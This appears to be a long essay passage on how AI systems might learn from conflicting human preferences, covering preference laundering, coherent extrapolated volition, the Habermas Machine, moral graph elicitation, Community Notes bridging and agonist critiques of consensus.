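The political theorist Robert Goodin thinks that rights come too late. They block a bad result, but only after the town has treated Carl's contempt as a reason for acting, which itself insults the people he despises. In *Laundering preferences*, Goodin (2010) proposes filtering the wishes before anyone adds them up. He looks for reasons to do this within people's own preferences, so that officials don't have to impose their ideals.

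One reason not to count hostile wishes is a bargain in which Carl gives up his wishes about other people's lives if they give up theirs about his. Ruth might readily accept a similar bargain, giving up private revenge if everyone else did the same and leaving the adviser to a court. But Carl has little reason to agree if he belongs to a secure majority. Goodin concedes that majorities will never need some minorities to hold back in return, and that only moral principles can then explain why majorities tolerate rules protecting them.

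Another reason is that people have preferences about their preferences. If Carl is ashamed of his dislike and wishes he could get rid of it, we respect him by ignoring it. If he is proud of it, this argument fails.

Goodin also argues that a sadist implicitly wants society to respect his victims. Humiliating a person satisfies him more than kicking a dog only because other people recognise the person's dignity, so a public policy that treated his victims like dogs would spoil his pleasure. The argument is ingenious, but it doesn't apply to Carl, who wants immigrants to have less money and may not care whether anyone respects them.

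Goodin accepts that some perverse wishes will survive, and that we may have to appeal to ideals after all. He also suggests that legislatures ban racist arguments from their debates. He admits that racist laws could still pass, but thinks the gesture would protect people's self-respect. A developer who deleted Carl's insults but trained on his votes would be making a similar gesture, and the system could still learn to treat immigrants worse.

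### Growing up together

Harsanyi's "true" preferences belong to one person reasoning well. Yudkowsky's more ambitious proposal, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), was that a future AI system far more capable than people should predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together". It should then act where those wishes agreed.

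Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who has decided to kill Steve. Fred says that Steve hurts people and somebody has to stop him. But a system that could examine Fred's mind would find that he simply hates Steve and has made up the justification. It would also find that Fred believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified that he had wanted to kill Steve. Yudkowsky therefore concludes that Fred's extrapolated wishes don't include Steve's death.

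Growing up together means the system also predicts how people would influence one another. It might predict that Carl would stop disliking immigrants after years of working and raising children alongside them. Yudkowsky thinks this process would bring out the best in people, but says he isn't sure.

If Carl's dislike didn't fade, it would be one wish among billions. Agreement would depend on the strength and clarity of people's wishes as well as their number, so a weak, confused preference held by 60% of people could lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%. The system would also need less agreement to prevent an action than to take one. Carl would therefore find it hard to get the system to harm immigrants, who would object strongly, but a determined minority who shared his dislike might be able to block a plan to help immigrants.

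Yudkowsky had doubts about these rules when he published them, and came to see them as something people might adopt later instead of part of the initial design. The system would leave the options open where humanity's choice was still unpredictable. It should fail visibly and safely if people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate. A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, keeps the central condition that the system acts only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agree.

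Ruth might do better under this proposal than under the others. If she still wanted the adviser in prison after learning everything about him, her wish would survive. Most people might agree that swindlers should face some penalty, though they might never agree on how long he should serve.

In a discussion of the post *CEV*, one critic objected that the further we extrapolate people's wishes, the less likely they are to agree. Carl may wish to be more tolerant, while his neighbour may wish to be a purer nationalist. If each became more like the person he wanted to be, they would disagree more. The critic preferred to combine people's present wishes first and then extrapolate the result.

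Yudkowsky's proposal also does not justify today's developers in overruling people. He warns that we are bad at predicting what our friends would want on reflection, and too fond of interfering for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks a human helper should accept Fred's answer.

### Is there a purer self to find?

All of these corrections assume that we can separate what someone really wants from what distorts it. Economists face the same problem when they try to judge what is good for people who choose inconsistently. In one experiment, workers chose between an apple and a chocolate bar to be delivered a week later, and their choice depended on whether the researchers asked them early or late in the afternoon. Similarly, Ruth may want the adviser to serve two years just after she has had lunch with a friend, and ten just after she has looked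 at her bank balance.

In *The Econ within or the Econ above*, Beck (2022) describes a dispute about whether such people have "purified" preferences. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argue that the idea assumes a rational agent inside each of us, trapped in a faulty psychological shell. No plausible psychological theory supports this, so there may be no fact about how many years the real Ruth wants. Daniel Hausman replies that we can often correct a preference without assuming an inner agent. If a woman cares about her health, knows that sugar binges damage it and regrets every one, we can reasonably say she would avoid them if she were fully rational.

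Beck develops this reply by defining purified preferences as the ones a person would have if their attitudes fitted together rationally. These preferences don't have to come from a hidden process in the brain. He accepts that the account faces other challenges, but it doesn't assume an inner agent.

It also helps with Fred, whose wish to kill conflicts with his belief about hatred. But it can't remove every hostile wish. If Carl dislikes immigrants, approves of disliking them and has no beliefs that conflict with this, there is no inconsistency to correct, so a developer who wants to ignore his wish needs a moral argument against it.

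Under another test, proposed by the philosopher Richard Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid thought about the consequences of satisfying it and of leaving it unsatisfied. Harsanyi objected that this puts an arbitrary procedure above a person's own judgment. On Brandt's test, an addict's craving would be rational if reflection failed to remove it, even if the addict had concluded that he would be better off without it.

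Anger can raise the opposite problem. If Ruth went over the fraud every day for a year, she might stop wanting the adviser in prison, either because she understood him better or because she was worn out. She might also end the year calm and just as sure that he belongs there. A developer who assumes that her true wishes are the ones without anger has rejected her wish to see him in prison before she starts to reflect on it.

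### Who decides what is hostile?

These methods also give power to whoever applies them. If an AI company excluded hostile wishes, it could classify a campaign to prosecute its own directors as malice. Dworkin's rule leaves less room for this, since it depends only on whose life a wish concerns, but it would still exclude the campaigners' wish because that wish is about the directors. Yudkowsky's proposal could leave the most room, because outsiders can't easily check a prediction about what people would want after growing up together.

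A developer can partly distinguish Ruth's wish from Carl's by asking what would change their minds. If a colleague had forged the adviser's signature, Ruth would want the colleague punished instead. She might also accept that her own brother should go to prison if he had done the same thing. Carl may say that immigrants are criminals, but if he also wants the ones who have never broken a law to be poorer, he isn't asking for justice. People can lie in their answers, and some wishes will be only partly about justice. But the questions at least concern people's reasons, which a list of forbidden emotions ignores.

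Even if Ruth's wish passes, its strength shouldn't determine the adviser's sentence. Suppose he stole the same amount from another client, who has forgiven him. If victims' wishes determined the penalty, he would serve longer for stealing from Ruth than for stealing from the other client. Courts usually avoid much of this problem by treating a victim's complaint as a reason to investigate, then applying the same rule however angry the victim is. A value learner could treat Ruth's wish similarly, as evidence that someone may have wronged her, without adding her desire for his suffering to the total.

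## Can people work through a conflict before a system learns from it?

People who rate AI outputs rarely get to hear and answer those who disagree with them, as a man like Ruth's adviser can before a court sentences him. Their first reactions go into a dataset, and a formula settles any conflict between them. Some researchers have tried to get people to respond to one another first, usually with a language model relaying their messages.

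### Drafting a statement together

The best-tested system of this kind is the Habermas Machine from Google DeepMind. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in the UK, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A group of about five people spends 15 minutes on each question:

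1. Each person privately writes a short opinion and the reasons for it.
2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A personalised reward model uses each person's opinion to predict how they would rank the drafts.
3. The system runs a simulated election with these predicted rankings, in which everyone counts equally. The group sees the leading drafts and ranks them, and the winner becomes its first statement.
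4. Each person privately writes a critique of that statement. The system uses the critiques to draft revised versions, and the group ranks those too.
5. Everyone chooses between the first statement and the best revised one.

Participants never talk to one another directly. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the simulated election also uses preferences the system has inferred. If the system misreads someone, the draft that person would have liked best may drop out before anyone sees it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that this may happen more often to people who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views.

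The 2024 team compared the machine with human mediators by making one member of each of 75 groups the mediator and offering them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. People preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56% of the time. The mediators had some training but weren't professionals, and this comparison had no critique stage. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view.

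### What happened to the minority's critiques

In the main experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the first one 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later, so the team ran another experiment in which some revised statements came from a version of the machine that wasn't given the critiques. Groups ranked the statements written using the critiques higher.

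Tessler and colleagues also measured where each statement stood between the two sides, using software that converts text into numbers. On a scale from 0 (the majority's opinions) to 100 (the minority's), the first statements averaged 29, matching the minority's average 29% share of the group. After the critiques, the statements averaged 36. The minority's objections therefore gave it more influence on the text than its size alone would have.

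But people's own opinions moved slightly more towards the majority. The majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%. In one set of groups, the share whose members were all on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Minority members may have heard a good argument or may have given in, and these figures don't show which. A developer who collected ratings only after the discussion would have fewer dissenting labels and no record of why the dissent had shrunk.

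People who read others' opinions without a mediator did not converge in this way. However, in an exploratory analysis, people converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI. The team repeated the study with a representative UK sample of 200 people and got similar results. This appears to be the only replication so far.

### Does approval show that people reasoned together?

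People can approve of a statement because they have taken in one another's reasons, or because its wording offends nobody. Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, argues that the Habermas Machine's results can't distinguish these explanations, and suggests testing it with the Deliberative Reason Index. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as "this would cost too much", and rank some policies. For each pair of people, researchers calculate how similar their ratings of the considerations are and how similar their policy rankings are, both as correlations. The index is then:

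1 − 2 × (average gap between the two correlations)

Suppose two people's correlation is −0.5 for both the considerations and the policies. They disagree about a great deal, but they score a perfect 1 because the gap between the two correlations is zero. Two others have similar concerns (0.8) but quite different policy rankings (0.2), so their gap is 0.6 and they score 1 − 2 × 0.6, or −0.2. A group can therefore improve its score without moving closer to agreement, if its members come to see how their different concerns lead to different policies. Across twelve human citizens' assemblies, the index rose by about 0.10 on average.

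Flechtner reports results for groups made up entirely of AI agents. Their discussions were about as respectful and well argued as human ones, but their scores on the index rose by at most 0.03, and they started with about a third as much diversity of opinion as human groups. These results are a good reason not to replace human participants with simulated ones. They are weaker evidence about the Habermas Machine, because people write the opinions and critiques there and Flechtner doesn't apply the index to it.

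Other studies give reasons to be careful about how an AI system mediates. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), groups with an AI facilitator sent almost 60% more messages agreeing with a proposed choice, and their odds of a unanimous vote were more than four times as high. More agreement isn't necessarily better, since the students who agreed too early in the pilot experiment usually chose the wrong candidate. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, and every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions.

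Rewording a dissenter's message can also weaken it. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied junior group members who disagreed with senior ones. The juniors were more satisfied when an AI system added counterarguments of its own. When it also paraphrased and posted their private messages, they wrote more but felt less safe and less influential. Senior members often discounted what the AI posted, and the juniors no longer felt the words were theirs.

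Larger groups create another problem. Tessler and colleagues suggest that 1,000 residents could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the system could then look for agreement among the tables' statements. But if 5% of residents hold some view and are spread at random, about 60 tables will have nobody who holds it. Most of the others will have only one such person, so the view could disappear at the first stage.

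### Asking what lies behind a position

The Habermas Machine starts from people's positions and is meant to find wording they can share. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) propose moral graph elicitation, which is meant to find what people care about underneath those positions. They tried it with 500 Americans and three prompts. One was from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another was from a parent whose son wouldn't do his homework, and the third was a question about what weapons the 6 January rioters used.

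Each participant picked a prompt and told a chatbot what an AI model should consider when answering it. If someone replied with a slogan such as "abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about choices they had made, or about people they admired and what those people would pay attention to. It turned the answers into a "values card", a short list of things to look for. On one card, these might be ways to help the girl make her own choice, and on another, people in her life with more experience. The list had to leave out merely practical criteria. For example, when you choose a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, checking that it is open is merely practical, while wanting it to be quiet enough for a real conversation may reflect a value.

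GPT-4 then wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. A majority of yes votes created a link between the two values. The finished graph had 85 values and 100 links. The researchers used PageRank, a method for ranking web pages, to find the best value for each situation. If people judge value B wiser than A, and C wiser than B, then C also gets some credit for the first judgment.

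This can give a knowledgeable minority more influence than a vote would. In 60 conversations, participants said they had had or considered an abortion, and they most often expressed the value "informed autonomy". As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to the top when ranked by PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes. Nobody had to decide in advance who the experts were, though the result covers only one value in one scenario.

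About 89% of participants thought their own value had ended up in a fair position, and 75% said they had gained respect for other participants. But GPT-4 had written the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing half the participants the same two values with the direction of change reversed would help measure this effect.

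The method may also avoid some conflicts instead of resolving them. A woman who thinks abortion is murder and a man who supports abortion rights might both want the girl to talk to someone wiser. They would still disagree about whether the system should tell her where to find a clinic. Klingefjord and colleagues left out the roughly 4% of conflicts they couldn't reconcile, which leaves those cases to the model. They expect disputes that are really about power to appear as loops, where each value seems wiser than the next, and suggest settling those by a vote or with separate models. They hadn't yet tested how a model trained on the graph would behave.

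### Rewarding agreement between opponents

Both procedures take people at least a quarter of an hour. Bridging methods need only ratings, and reward statements that appeal to people who usually disagree. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter, where users write notes that correct or add context to misleading posts. It used majority rule until March 2022, when, as Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, describe, it began to require support from different points of view. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, give its scoring formula:

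predicted rating = μ + i_p + i_s + f_p × f_s

Here μ is how favourable ratings are overall, i_p is how generously this person rates, and i_s is how much people like this note whichever side they are on. The two f terms place the person and the note along the main line of disagreement, which the software finds from patterns in the ratings. If a note pleases only one side, the last term accounts for much of its support, and i_s stays low. X uses i_s to decide which notes to show.

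If 80 raters belong to one camp and 20 to the other, and all are equally generous, the bridging score is halfway between the two camps' approval rates.

| Note | Larger camp | Smaller camp | All raters | Bridging score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatters the larger camp | 90% | 10% | 74% | 50% |
| Acceptable to both | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Appeals to the smaller camp | 15% | 95% | 31% | 55% |

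A majority vote would put the first note at the top, while bridging would put the second note there. Bridging also raises the third note's score considerably, because the smaller camp counts as much as the larger one. But the third note stays hidden if the publication threshold is 60%.

Konya and colleagues combined bridging with discussion in a much harder setting. Between April and July 2024, they worked with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, who first met in separate groups to name their red lines. The Israeli Jewish group's red lines included any justification of the attack of 7 October. When Israeli and Palestinian facilitators reviewed this red line, some worried that it would also stop people from explaining why the attack had happened. They agreed that justifying the attack meant claiming it was morally right, while explaining it meant describing its causes. A vote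 on the original wording could have recorded the objection but couldn't have produced this distinction.

In the final joint round, five demands to world leaders each won at least 90% agreement in all three groups: Israeli Jews, Palestinians with Israeli citizenship, and Palestinians living in Gaza or the West Bank. The top-ranked demand was for an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages. However, the participants had all chosen to work for peace, so their agreement is weak evidence of what the wider populations would support.

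People can also agree on a principle because it is vague. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise an earlier project that used bridging to choose principles for an AI model. One of the principles was "The AI should always do the right thing", which people could all approve of even if they wanted opposite things from an AI system.

### A minority that is right and alone

Suppose the third note in the table correctly warns that a herbal remedy damages the liver, but the larger camp trusts the remedy. Better evidence will raise the note's score only if it persuades members of that camp, because the formula has no term for evidence. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, warns that bridging may neglect contentious claims that can be verified as true or false.

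A minority scattered across both camps does even worse. If only five toxicologists among the 100 raters recognise the danger, they don't form a camp, and the formula treats the note as one that hardly anyone on either side found helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out a separate problem in small language communities, which may not have enough raters on both sides for any note to qualify.

Raters can also withhold approval for partisan reasons. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), which studied notes that appeared and later disappeared, found that raters with dissimilar views tended to rate notes negatively, especially notes that cited high-quality sources. In simulations in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), the suppression rate, which measures how often the algorithm holds back helpful notes, was about 1% when everyone rated every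 note but over 40% in larger, more realistic datasets. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites simulations in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, could suppress the notes they targeted. It also describes how accounts can pretend to belong to opposing camps and then agree.

This may be an acceptable drawback for a fact-checking service that wants to keep partisan notes off its site. But if a developer used the same score to choose training data, the system could learn to leave out the warning about the liver.

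### Do raters reward constructive language?

A developer could instead reward answers for being constructive, whoever agrees with them. In *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment*, Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025) tested whether people's ratings already favor constructive answers. They used software to score answers in more than 7,500 PRISM conversations for qualities such as compassion and reasoning. The table shows how ratings changed when the software's estimated probability that an answer had a given quality rose by ten percentage points.

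| Quality | Odds of being the top-rated answer | Typical score |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and nuance | +11% | +13% |
| Curiosity | +3% | −2% |
| Personal stories | −4% | −6% |
| Toxicity | +8% | −6% |

The published percentages are a tenth of the effect of a 100-point rise. The percentages here differ because the effect compounds. Compassion raised scores by only about 2%, so a system trained on ordinary ratings would learn to argue well more than to care about the other side.

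Toxicity lowered an answer's typical score but made it more likely to be rated highest, mainly in conversations about controversial subjects. Perhaps toxic answers delighted some people and repelled others, or the software mistook frank answers for toxic ones. Either way, a dataset that records only the winner of each comparison would reward toxicity, while the full scores would also show how much people disliked it. People who wrote toxic prompts rated toxic answers higher than others did, so a system that adapted to each user could become more hostile toward users who were already hostile.

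### Should the conflict stay open?

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argues that deliberation cannot end in a rational consensus. In her view, conflict between values is permanent, and any consensus reflects who held power when people reached it and leaves somebody out. Presenting that consensus as the reasonable view makes the people it leaves out look unreasonable. Mouffe defends what she calls agonism, in which democracy turns enemies into adversaries who keep fighting for their own side but accept the other side's right to do the same.

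The peacebuilding project shows why her objection matters. Konya and colleagues gave each group equal weight in the final vote, but that didn't make the groups equally powerful outside it. They also left words such as "occupation" out of their own account, because they wanted to stay neutral and let any political positions come from the participants. They acknowledged that such terms were central to many participants' experience. Someone who agrees with Mouffe could reply that neutral language favours one side if it makes the other side's main grievance harder to see.

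According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never wanted deliberation to be steered towards consensus, so a machine that optimises for consensus may undermine the free discussion he had in mind.

Tessler and colleagues answer that common ground doesn't have to mean a shared conclusion, because a group statement can record that members agree on one point and disagree on another. They cite Mouffe on the value of recognising legitimate differences. This is reasonable, but the Habermas Machine selects drafts by how highly it predicts people will rank them, so it will describe a disagreement plainly only if people prefer that to a smoother version. One check would be to ask minority members whether the final statement includes their objection in terms they accept.

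The evidence gives each side some support. When the representative UK sample discussed nine political questions, opinion shifted in a common direction on five, including asylum policy and prison numbers, but didn't move at all on Brexit. About 15 minutes of written exchanges on each question is a weak test of whether a conflict is permanent, but the results give no reason to expect discussion to end most conflicts.

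In 2025, Joel Leibo and colleagues proposed designing AI systems for lasting disagreement. They reject the assumption that rational people would converge on one ethics if they talked for long enough. They want systems to follow the norms of their setting and community, adapt as those norms change, and answer to several overlapping authorities instead of one. For instance, a moderation system could allow blasphemous jokes on a comedy forum and remove them from a parish noticeboard, without anyone deciding which community is right.

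This removes the pressure to agree, but it can move the problem inside each community. If only one parishioner likes the jokes, whoever sets the parish's rules can outvote or ignore her. Some decisions also can't differ between communities. When the United States revised its rules for allocating donated kidneys, patients, doctors and advocates disagreed about how much weight to give age, urgency and time on the waiting list. As Tessler and colleagues recount, public consultations eventually produced a ten-variable formula that doctors and patient groups widely praised, but the process took 20 years. People who still think the formula gives too much weight to age are bound by it anyway. They could challenge it more easily if its designers had recorded their objections and set a date to reconsider them.
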